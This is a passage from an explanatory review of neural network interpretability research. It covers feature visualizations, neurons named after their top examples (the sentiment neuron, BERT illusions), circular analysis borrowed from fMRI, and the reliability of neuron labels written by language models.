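| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mix of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The synthetic images gave no measurable advantage over photographs on a task that should have favored them. Much of the score did not depend on reference images, since always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered scores 63 percent. Inattention is unlikely to explain the results, because the two lead authors took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

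The averages hide large differences between neurons. People did well on one neuron that appeared to prefer yellow and black, but were close to guessing on many others. A square patch of fixed size is also a crude intervention and may cover only part of what matters. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore do not rule out that synthetic images would help with finer interventions.

### Newer networks and less extreme images

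These experiments used a network from 2014 or 2015, and later networks might have been easier to interpret. A larger network has more neurons, so each one might serve fewer purposes. The 2023 study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel compared nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses about 767 randomly chosen neurons, in the same kind of task that Borowski and colleagues used.

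No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored somewhat lower. People were right about 80 percent of the time with photographs as references, and synthetic images were less helpful for every network the researchers tested them on. Some of that gap may exist because others had tuned the method's settings for GoogLeNet, although the researchers set the most important ones automatically for each network to make the comparison fairer. Synthetic images worked considerably better on a network trained to resist adversarial examples, but photographs still worked better there.

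In the standard task, the two test photographs come from the very ends of a neuron's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues found a more serious problem when they repeated the task for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs, and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic. So a person could learn from the reference images to recognize a neuron's most extreme inputs and still know little about the next strongest.

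This harder test would be unfair if a neuron's strongest activations formed a separate group with its own cause. The researchers checked the distributions and found a single hump that tapers off smoothly. They do concede that the study assumes each neuron is a sensible thing to explain. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, low scores may reflect the choice to study single neurons as much as the quality of the pictures.

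### How a network processes the images

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a network handles a synthetic picture of a cat in the way it handles a photograph of one. They studied the final layer of InceptionV1, where each neuron stands for a known class. For every earlier layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three pairings: two photographs of the same class (s_same), two photographs of different classes (s_diff), and a photograph with the visualization of its class (s_vis). They then put the last of these on a scale:

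(s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

A score of 1 means the visualization resembles a photograph of its class as much as another photograph of that class does, and a score of 0 means it resembles one no more than a photograph of something unrelated does. The scores were near 0 through the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a photograph of a cat were about as similar to those for a cat visualization as to those for a photograph of a pizza. The scores rose only in the last third.

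Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. The evidence is strong for classes in the final layer. A synthetic cat would be expected to differ from a photograph in color and fine texture, but the network also processes the two differently in layers that respond to parts of objects. The result is less informative about neurons in early layers, because visualizations go through only a few processing steps before reaching them. It also comes from a single network and one method of making the visualizations.

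The paper's mathematical argument is more general. At best, feature visualization finds the inputs at which a neuron's activation f is highest and lowest, along with those two values. Someone who knows only this can always guess the midpoint for every other input, and will never be wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method of reading the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general. For any neuron, there could be another with the same two images for which the prediction is off by at least this much on some input. No method can even be guaranteed to tell whether an input's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

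A function's extremes don't generally determine its values in between. Suppose f never decreases, and rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1. It might jump at x = 0.01 or at x = 0.99, and its extremes would be the same. If f is known to be a straight line, the extremes determine it completely. But with two or more inputs, and an image has many thousands, they don't determine even a linear function. They show whether each input raises or lowers the output, but not how strongly.

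These worst-case results don't conflict with the 82 percent that Borowski's participants achieved, because pictures can be informative about many actual neurons without being reliable for all of them. The proof shows that how a picture was made is not enough reason to trust it, so each interpretation needs its own test. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can make a visualization misrepresent a neuron while the network behaves almost normally on photographs. They recommend using the pictures to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it.

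### When the picture was right

Independent tests largely supported what the visualizations suggested about curve detectors. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 whose visualizations show curves at different angles, focusing mostly on one called 3b:379. Many of the photographs that activate this neuron most show clocks, so on that evidence it could have been a clock detector. Tests with plain drawings of curves showed that it responds to the curves themselves. Some drawings raised its activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs, and changes in color or brightness made little difference.

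Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the neuron's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images without curves. The images came from the neuron's whole range of activation. When the neuron responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve.

The weaker responses were less clear. The neuron is active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly. Cammarata had taken the same number of images from each band of activation, so strong responses were far more common in the sample than in the dataset. When the images are reweighted to match how often each level of activation occurs, the neuron responds weakly or not at all to most of those classified as curves. Cammarata and colleagues argue that strong responses matter more to the rest of the network, so they multiplied the probability density of each activation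 by its size. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's output.

They attribute the rest to noisy images and labeling errors, because a further set of pictures revealed faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked. They even suggest that the neuron is better than a person at finding curves. This evidence is weaker than the drawings, because the further pictures are also feature visualizations, built from the earlier neurons that feed into 3b:379, and many of those neurons detect lines and curves. Such pictures could easily show a curve where the photograph has none.

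The drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in a curve's angle or bend could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the neuron is a more fragile detector than its clean picture implies. But the visualizations also led to the discovery that the neurons respond to short lines sticking out at right angles from the curve, which appear in the images like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues have several possible explanations for this response but don't favor any of them.

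The evidence from the weights, including the hand-built neurons in *Curve Circuits*, makes the overall interpretation of the curve detectors hard to doubt. It is less clear how far that evidence supports trusting pictures of other neurons. Cammarata and colleagues say that they understood the basics of the curve detectors at first glance, and that a glance is usually enough to see the main function of a group of neurons. But curves are simple shapes that a researcher can easily draw and vary, and the curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels. One layer later, the same researchers found a neuron that looked like a detector of upward-facing curves, with confusing responses at two other angles. They learned from photographs that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

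## Neurons named after their strongest examples

Researchers often name a neuron by ranking real photographs or texts instead of making a synthetic image. In a dataset D, the top-activating example of neuron i is the item x with the highest activation aᵢ(x):

x* = argmax aᵢ(x), over all x in D

If the ten or so highest-ranked items have something in common, the researcher names the neuron after it.

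The method also works for text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a language model neuron whose activation is highest on verbs such as "announced" and "whispered", which makes it look like a "speech-verb detector". Its lowest activations are mostly on "is" and "are", which a list of top examples would leave out.

Names like this are easy to repeat. Fortune (2021) reported that OpenAI researchers had found neurons in an image network that were associated with "one particular label or concept". OpenAI had compared them to "grandmother" neurons, cells in the human brain that may respond to one specific image or idea.

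### Random directions look meaningful too

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave an early reason to doubt the practice of naming neurons after their strongest examples. They ranked images by how strongly each one activated a single neuron, and then by how strongly it activated a randomly weighted combination of neurons, called a random direction. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the top images for one neuron shared a rounded stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They found similar results with photographs in AlexNet, an image classifier. They concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for this kind of inspection.

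Their evidence was informal, since they judged a few rows of images by eye. Later measurements showed that single neurons match human concepts more closely than random directions do. Still, random directions can also produce coherent lists of strongest examples and meaningful synthetic images, so neither is enough to show that a neuron has a special meaning.

### The sentiment neuron

The most famous named neuron in a language model was found by a stronger method than reading top examples. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text, roughly one character. The model has 4,096 neurons that serve as its memory, which it updates as it processes text. Radford and colleagues took the neurons' final values for each review and trained a simple classifier on them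 to tell positive reviews from negative ones, with a penalty that favors using few neurons. The classifier reached 91.8 percent accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard test made of sentences from movie reviews, beating the previous best of 90.2 percent. When they inspected the classifier's weights, they found one neuron that tracked sentiment.

Radford and colleagues plotted a histogram of the neuron's final values on full-length IMDB movie reviews. It had two separate humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. They also colored six reviews green and red to show how the neuron's value changed as the model read. They drew these six at random, but from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews. Finally, they fixed the neuron at +1 or −1 while the model wrote. At +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1, "A waste of time and money." Some of the negative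 samples also contained praise.

A threshold on this one neuron classified 92.30 percent of the IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 neurons. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that a single number represents "almost all information the model retains that is relevant to sentiment analysis". OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the public announcement, repeated the claim and described the neuron as a "direct dial" for the sentiment of generated text.

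The story spread beyond specialists. Futurism's *The Sentiment Neuron* retold it with an infographic and quoted OpenAI's line about the model "discovering the concept of sentiment". People could watch the neuron at work and see it control the text, and its name described what it did. The paper's more lasting fame comes from showing that a model can learn useful abstractions just by predicting text. One researcher's history, *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, calls it "GPT-0".

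In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much the classifier depended on the neuron. They trained new classifiers with and without it on four sets of reviews: SST and MR (both short movie reviews), CR (customer reviews of products) and IMDB.

| Neurons available to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
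| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving the neuron out lowered the score by at most 0.66 percentage points and slightly raised it on SST, so the other neurons contain nearly everything a classifier needs. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random groups of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on SST, though a classifier with 100 inputs has an advantage over one with a single input. The table also shows that IMDB, the dataset behind the "almost all" claim, was the most favorable of the four. On the others, using the neuron alone lowered the score by about three points.

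This experiment removed the neuron from the classifier's inputs but left the language model intact, so it does not show whether the model needs the neuron to write reviews. Radford and colleagues' experiment with fixed values shows that the neuron can influence the writing. The neuron therefore tracks sentiment in reviews, but the name "the sentiment neuron" encourages people to conclude, mistakenly, that it is the place where the model stores sentiment.

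Donnelly and Roegiest also found that adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in SST reduced the accuracy of the classifier with all 4,096 neurons from 91.76 to 52.17 percent, about as good as guessing. Averaging the neurons' values over the whole text, instead of using only their final values, largely prevented the drop.

Evidence from newer models gives some support to the idea that sentiment has a simple representation. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that a single direction captures most of the information about sentiment in a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes their behavior. However, a direction can involve many neurons.

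### Do networks need selective neurons?

Researchers tested the importance of easily named neurons more generally in image classifiers, where they can measure how strongly a neuron prefers one class. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the neuron's mean activation for its favorite class and μ_rest is its mean activation for all the others. A neuron that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. A neuron that responds only to dogs scores 1.

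Morcos and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time in three networks and measured how much performance suffered. In a network for handwritten digits, a neuron's selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage from removing it (0.095). In a network for small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective neurons tended to do less damage, mainly in the early layers. In a larger ImageNet classifier, selective neurons were no more important than others. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading. They added that they had tested selectivity for whole classes and not for simpler features, so their result is weak evidence about neurons such as curve detectors.

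Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, showed that average accuracy hides some of the damage caused by removing a neuron. They removed a neuron that responds to beds from a network that recognizes 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percent and on bedrooms by 15 percent. Averaged over 365 classes, a 23-point drop in one class changes the total by only 0.06 points. Across the layer, removing more selective neurons tended to do more damage to the class most affected. Removing almost any neuron will hurt some class by chance, but the classes that lost the most accuracy usually matched what the neuron's top images showed, so in these cases the names did indicate what the network used the neurons for.

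Another problem with removing one neuron at a time is that others may duplicate its work. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this by changing how networks learn. They trained networks to minimize

classification error − α · (average selectivity)

A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive α encourages it. In one network, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 percent. In another, reducing it by a factor of 2.5 did not lower accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2 percent. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network. Tests also checked that the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity from single neurons into directions. These results show that a network can classify well without selective neurons, but an ordinary network that has learned them may still use them.

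*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, including Leavitt and Morcos, 2023) helped explain why networks have neurons that respond mainly to one class. It followed an ImageNet network through training. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then fell in the early and middle layers. Penalizing selectivity from the start harmed the network for as long as the penalty stayed on, while a penalty that began after the first pass made little difference. In the last layers, selective neurons remained more important than randomly chosen ones throughout training. A middle-layer neuron's clear preference for one class may therefore be left over from early training, but the same preference near the output probably matters.

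### An illusion in BERT

None of these experiments tests whether a neuron's name would change with a different dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that it often does. BERT's final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each as the activation of one neuron. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels.

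Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among the Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Each list alone suggests a clear name for the neuron, but the three names have nothing in common.

To measure how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences from one dataset. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which dataset the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them.

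| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top sentences | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction's top sentences | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns in the top sentences were also stronger, covering almost seven sentences out of ten on average, compared with five in the random sets that had a pattern. So the annotators were not just imagining them. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. This result, from a blind procedure with a baseline, supports the earlier claim by Szegedy and colleagues.

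The patterns in neurons' top sentences changed from one dataset to another. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets, whereas a neuron with one stable meaning would have about one. They do not report how many neurons kept the same pattern in all four datasets, and they had only five to eight sets of top sentences for each dataset.

A larger analysis of single words measured how often a trend held across datasets. For each neuron, the researchers divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7 percent (2/5!) of neuron-word pairs. Within a single dataset, 23 to 30 percent of the pairs had one, but only 1.9 percent had one in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce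 in four datasets at once, so some directions in BERT do have a consistent meaning. The words with the most trends were mainly common ones such as "can", "is" and "are".

### Why each dataset suggests a different name

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to geometry. If each sentence is a point in a space with 768 dimensions, the four datasets form separate clouds, and a simple classifier could usually tell which cloud a sentence came from. Suppose m is the center of one cloud. The activation of a sentence x in direction v is then

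v·x = v·m + v·(x − m)

The first term is the same for every sentence in the dataset, so the ranking depends only on how each sentence differs from the rest. The top-ranked sentences are those farthest in direction v. A dataset in another part of the space has different sentences at that extreme.

This explains why the lists differ but not why each one has a pattern. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at any one edge are likely to resemble each other. To test this, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how closely the distances among a direction's top sentences matched the distances between those sentences and their nearest neighbors. On a scale from 0 to 1, directions with a visible pattern scored 0.026 and those without one scored 0.010. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores are low, so closeness is probably only part of the explanation.

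Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The most distant 1 percent of the Quora questions filled 48 percent of the places in the top-ten lists, and one question about a Dr. Dre lyric appeared on the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted after the researchers removed these outliers. Annotators were another source of error, since one found an average of 0.56 patterns per list and another found 1.6.

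The original names could still be right if each neuron has one true trigger that some datasets lack. If songs activate neuron 221 strongly and nothing in the novels does, the pattern in the novels may be meaningless. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top-ten activations for every pair of datasets and found that their ranges overlapped in 38 percent of cases. In those cases, the two lists activate the neuron about equally, so neither is better evidence of a true trigger. In the other 62 percent, one dataset may lack the trigger. The study covers only BERT's final layer, apart from an informal look at two earlier ones, and neurons elsewhere may behave differently.

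### What a label from one dataset establishes

A label based on one dataset fairly describes which items in that dataset activate the neuron most. It could be useful to someone who runs the model only on Quora questions, but it does not establish what the neuron responds to in other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence of "dataset-level" directions, along which a concept steadily becomes more common within one dataset but not in others. Even the evidence for the sentiment neuron is limited in this way. All four datasets in Donnelly and Roegiest's table consist of reviews, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model performs worse as text becomes less like a review.

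Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) applies this advice to neurons that promote a particular next word. It uses the Pile, a large collection of texts from many sources, and reports that each set of top prompts came from at least two of those sources. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text. Requiring two sources is a weak check, because one source may still supply most of the top examples when the whole collection is ranked together. Ranking each source separately, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, is a better test.

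Researchers can also give a neuron more than one name. *NeuronScope* (2026) prompts language models to label each neuron with every distinct condition that activates it. This could produce three descriptions of neuron 221 instead of one, but only if the examples included questions, encyclopedia articles and novels.

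## Labels tested on the examples that suggested them

Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a neuron's apparent meaning often changed with the dataset. A name can also be wrong for the dataset that suggested it. A researcher who names a neuron after reading its top examples will naturally find that the name fits those examples. Testing a hypothesis on the data that suggested it is a mistake known as circular analysis. Brain-imaging researchers argued about it publicly in 2009, and their examples show that it can produce a large apparent effect where none exists.

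### Double dipping in brain imaging

Functional MRI (fMRI) scanners measure changes in blood oxygen, a rough sign of neural activity, in tens of thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Researchers usually select the voxels that respond in an interesting way and analyze those further. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) uses the term "double dipping" for using the same data to select voxels and to measure the effect in them. Every measurement includes noise, so selection favors voxels whose noise happens to look like the effect. Researchers who then measure the effect in the same data count that noise as evidence.

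They demonstrated this with scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They first used all the data to select voxels that responded differently in any two conditions. They then split the data, training a classifier on one half and testing it on the other. The classifier identified both the type of object and the type of judgment more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. It did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. After they corrected the selection, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, it fell to chance for the type of judgment and to about 75 percent for the type of object.

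Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, became suspicious because some published correlations were too high to be plausible. Measurement error limits how strongly two measures can correlate:

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability_A · reliability_B)

If a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and the brain-scan signal from a voxel has a reliability of 0.7, even a perfect relationship should give a correlation of only about 0.75. Many published correlations were higher, including one of 0.96. Vul and colleagues asked the research teams behind 55 articles how they had calculated their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 of the articles, the researchers had selected voxels because they correlated with a trait and then reported the correlation in those same voxels.

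To show how selecting voxels and measuring their correlation on the same data can mislead, Vul and colleagues simulated experiments with ten people and 10,000 voxels, using random numbers for the voxel activity and personality scores. They kept the voxels that correlated positively with the scores at p < 0.01. With ten people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.7 to pass, and dozens out of 10,000 pass by chance. The average activity of these voxels therefore correlates very strongly with the unrelated scores. A scatterplot of the result looks convincing because the points lie close to a line, with no outliers. Researchers had been publishing such plots to reassure readers, but Vul and colleagues call that reassurance "quite meaningless".

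Kriegeskorte and colleagues found this mistake, called circular analysis, at least once in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, though they did not think all of those papers were wrong in their main claims. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, called Vul et al.'s argument overstated and objected that it cast suspicion on sound statistical methods. Their objection affects how many published findings are in doubt, but not the results of the simulations.

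### A "baseball neuron"

The following example is invented. A researcher runs a million snippets of text through a language model and looks at one neuron. It fires on 10,000 of them, and the 20 with the highest activations are all about baseball, so the researcher calls it a baseball neuron. Someone then sorts the whole million by topic:

| | About baseball | About something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
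| Neuron fires | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |
| Neuron is silent | 2,400 | 987,600 | 990,000 |
| Total | 3,000 | 997,000 | 1,000,000 |

The label "baseball" fits all 20 of the examples that suggested it, but only 600 of the neuron's 10,000 firings are about baseball, a precision of 6 percent. The neuron fires on 600 of the 3,000 baseball snippets, a recall of 20 percent.

The neuron fires on 20 percent of baseball snippets but only 1 percent of all snippets, so the label reflects a real association with baseball. However, 94 percent of its firings are on snippets about something else, which a reader would not guess from the label.

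The comparison with brain imaging is not exact, because a network gives the same activation every time it processes the same text, so there is no measurement noise to select. In labeling, the circularity comes from choosing the name after reading the examples. Twenty snippets about baseball may also share numbers, surnames, the past tense and a newspaper style, so a researcher can nearly always find a name that fits. Testing the name on new examples removes this circularity. But if the new examples also come from the very top of the neuron's range, they may well be about baseball too, and the researcher still won't have examined the other 9,400 snippets.

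*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a milder version of this problem in real neurons. Several neurons activated on the names of particular kinds of athlete. When the researchers averaged each neuron's activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, most turned out to respond to words about a sport in general, and the "hockey player" neuron appeared to respond to Canadian things.

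### Labels written by a language model

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI automated the naming of neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure in three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 reads the excerpts that activate a neuron most, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short label.
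2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 reads the label and some text, without the real activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. **Score.** The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted activations s_t and the real ones a_t:

score = Σ(s_t − s̄)(a_t − ā) / √(Σ(s_t − s̄)² · Σ(a_t − ā)²)

Here s̄ and ā are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the neuron, and a score near 0 means they are useless.

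Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding score, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. To compute it, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL ran, then compared the change in the model's output with the change from fixing the neuron at its average activation. This tests whether the label captures what matters to the rest of the model, but it takes a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation.

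OpenAI published labels for all 307,200 neurons and reported that over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly". It also warned that even a high-scoring label might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation. The paper's title, which says that language models can explain neurons, is stronger than these findings.

### Choosing the test examples

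A label's score depends heavily on the text used to test it. The invented baseball label could get any of these results:

| Test examples | Result for "baseball" |
|---|---|
| The 20 snippets that suggested it | Correct on all 20 |
| Random snippets from the corpus | Correct on 98.8%; always predicting silence would be correct on 99% |
| 20 random snippets from the 10,000 that activate the neuron | Correct on about 1 |
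| 20 random snippets about baseball | Correct on about 4 |

Random text is a poor test of a label because most neurons are inactive most of the time. A small random sample may contain no activations, and a label can look accurate by predicting none. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random text. These scores were higher, but the mixture leaves out the middle of the neuron's activation range.

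Sampling examples from the whole range of activations fixes this. Recent studies often do so when they label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes examples from every quarter of the nonzero activations. It writes and tests the labels on separate sets of articles, using a different language model for each step. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a model has to sort 50 documents into bands by how strongly it predicts each one activates the feature, so recognizing the strongest cases is not enough.

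Researchers can reasonably cover the range of activation strengths in more than one way. *DECODE* (2026) divides the activating examples into four groups by rank, so most of its sample consists of weak activations, which are far more common. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) divides the range into four bands of equal width, which gives strong activations more weight. A label that describes only strong activations will score better on equal-width bands, so scores from the two methods are not comparable.

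A test also needs near misses, texts that resemble what activates the feature but do not activate it. The research group EleutherAI points out that random counterexamples are too easy. Almost any label about sport will correctly exclude a recipe, but testing whether "baseball" is too narrow or "sport" too broad requires a closer example, such as a basketball report. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* takes its near misses from text that activates a similar feature but not the one being tested. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* uses text on which the feature's activation stays below a threshold. It also scores each feature with another feature's label to measure how well a wrong label does.

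Researchers can also test whether a label is too broad by having a language model write new text that matches it and checking whether the feature fires. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains that this test penalizes labels that are too broad, whereas checking whether a label matches known activating examples penalizes labels that are too narrow. A label can do well on one test and fail the other. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found eight features that none of the new text activated, even though their labels scored above 0.9 on a standard test. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the new passages began with the triggering words.

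*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) writes each label from at most five top-activating samples. It then tests the label on held-out activating samples and random negatives, but not on near misses.

### Testing GPT-4's most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best GPT-2 XL labels, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each label, a language model listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put them into sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text that made the neuron fire and checked whether the label covered it.

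On average, the neurons fired on 64 percent of the words and phrases that the labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the text that made the neurons fire. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the baseball example, because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. By their definitions, "baseball" would have a precision of 20 percent and a recall of 6 percent.

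The mistakes were often surprising. A neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. A "color-related words" neuron fired on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta". The labels still had a combined score (F1) of 0.56, far better than the 0.00 for randomly assigned labels.

GPT-4's scores missed these errors because they came from only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if one of the five random excerpts happens to contain "2001". If a fraction p of all excerpts do, the chance of that is

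1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the wrong label will escape detection 99.5 percent of the time.

Huang and colleagues held the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed for them. They counted any activation above zero as firing, while OpenAI had said only that high-scoring labels account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the misses may therefore be weak activations that the labels were never meant to cover. This does not explain the error on "Thursday", where the neuron should fire according to its label but does not.

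Huang and colleagues also used activation patching to test whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. In one task, GPT-2 XL names the capital of a country. If the neurons with labels about locations represent which country the prompt is about, copying their activations from a prompt about another country should make the model name the other country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones, though they had a modest advantage on tasks involving numbers. Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. The comparison somewhat favored these neurons, because the researchers chose them by their activations on the test inputs. No single neuron changed the model's behavior on any task, so the labels probably failed partly because they described single neurons.

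SAE features can have the same problem. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences that the model has to complete by choosing the right one of two names. Fifteen SAE features responded very selectively to particular names, but the model still got 98 percent of the sentences right with all fifteen removed. The more selective features tended to have less effect on the output (r = −0.56). This is one small model on one task, but it shows that a feature can match its label very closely and still contribute little to the model's answers.

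Some labels are also too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels contained the phrase "related to". A label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" leaves it unclear whether pasta counts. Huang and colleagues suggest using a more formal language, and *Semantic Regexes* does this by writing labels in a structured notation.

### How much of a label's score is luck

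Researchers now use label scores to compare different kinds of SAE. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are stable enough for that. They scored features from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, while varying one part of the procedure at a time. To measure stability they used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

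The numerator is how much scores differ between features, and σ²_within is how much one feature's score changes from run to run. An ICC near 1 means that features keep their scores, and an ICC near 0 means that a feature's score on one run says nothing about its score on the next. For Pythia-160M, they found:

| What they varied | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | 0.18 |
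| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 |

The simulation score is the correlation that Bills and colleagues used. The detection score, a method from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), measures how well a language model can use the label to predict which passages activate the feature. Rewording a label made little difference to either score, but drawing different examples from the same corpus changed the scores almost completely. The random draw accounted for 59 percent of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7 percent.

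Average scores did not show this instability because the increases and decreases in individual features' scores roughly balanced out. The instability matters most when picking out particular features. By most of the measures, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as much as chance would predict, which with around 250 features is less than one shared feature on average. A paper that displays its ten highest-scoring features along with those same scores therefore repeats the mistake from brain imaging. Some of the ten scored high partly by chance, and their scores would probably fall on a new draw.

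A low ICC can also arise because the features in a sample are about equally easy to label, which leaves few real differences to detect. A change of corpus can legitimately alter a score if a feature responds only to a certain kind of text. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between two similar collections of general web text. They used a single scoring model and one layer of each language model, and they do not claim that the result holds everywhere. They recommend repeating the scoring on several random draws before interpreting any difference. Comparing the wording of labels from different runs cannot replace this, because the wording stays similar even when the scores change.

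### Plausible labels that activate nothing

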